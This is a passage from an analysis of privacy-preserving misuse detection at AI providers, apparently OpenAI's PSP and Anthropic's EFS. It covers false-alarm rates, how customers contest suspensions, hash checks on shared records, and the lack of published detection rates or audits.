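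A report from a victim raises the same difficulty. If the hospital gives Anthropic the stolen password, Anthropic could ask its customers to search their records for it. Honest customers would probably help, but an attacker would reply that they had found nothing, and Anthropic could not check.

### Correcting a false alarm

Customers can recognise most false alarms much more easily than providers can. In the earlier example, adding up scores wrongly flagged about 10,000 of a million users. If those million users were spread evenly over 1,000 companies, each company would have about ten false alarms to check. Its security team could often resolve one by phoning the person who approved a test.

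Under a system like PSP, the provider would receive about 10,066 signals, of which only 66 would be real. If it suspended every flagged user, it would cut off about 150 innocent people for each attacker. The severity rating should help, but a penetration tester's work may well receive the highest rating. OpenAI therefore has to tolerate many unexplained signals or ask customers to explain them.

To contest a suspension, a customer may have to give up some of the privacy PSP was meant to protect. OpenAI lets customers share relevant information to appeal or to clarify legitimate activity. If a bank's security team was testing an unpatched flaw in its payment system, the relevant information would be a description of that flaw. The bank could redact the details, but OpenAI would then have less reason to believe its explanation.

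Hashes would also help OpenAI check that the shared records were genuine. If OpenAI had kept a hash of each record, it could confirm that the customer hadn't edited the text. It could also ask for the exact records that triggered the alert, so the customer couldn't send only the innocent ones. The hash check works only on complete records, because redacting a single word changes the hash.

Knowing which flags were false alarms also helps improve the software. With EFS, Anthropic may never find out, because it doesn't see the conversation and the customer has no stated duty to report back. It could ask customers for a one-word verdict on each flag, such as "misuse", "authorised" or "mistake", which would reveal very little about their work. Dishonest customers would answer "authorised" every time, so the verdicts would be more useful for correcting common errors than for measuring misuse.

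OpenAI's announcement and documentation give no detection or false-alarm rate for PSP, and Anthropic's announcement gives neither for EFS. None of these documents reports an independent audit. Some companies have published more about comparable systems. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, covers the hardware Meta uses, how a server starts up and how a user's device verifies the server before connecting. These details give outside researchers specific claims about privacy to test, but they don't show how many attackers a system catches.
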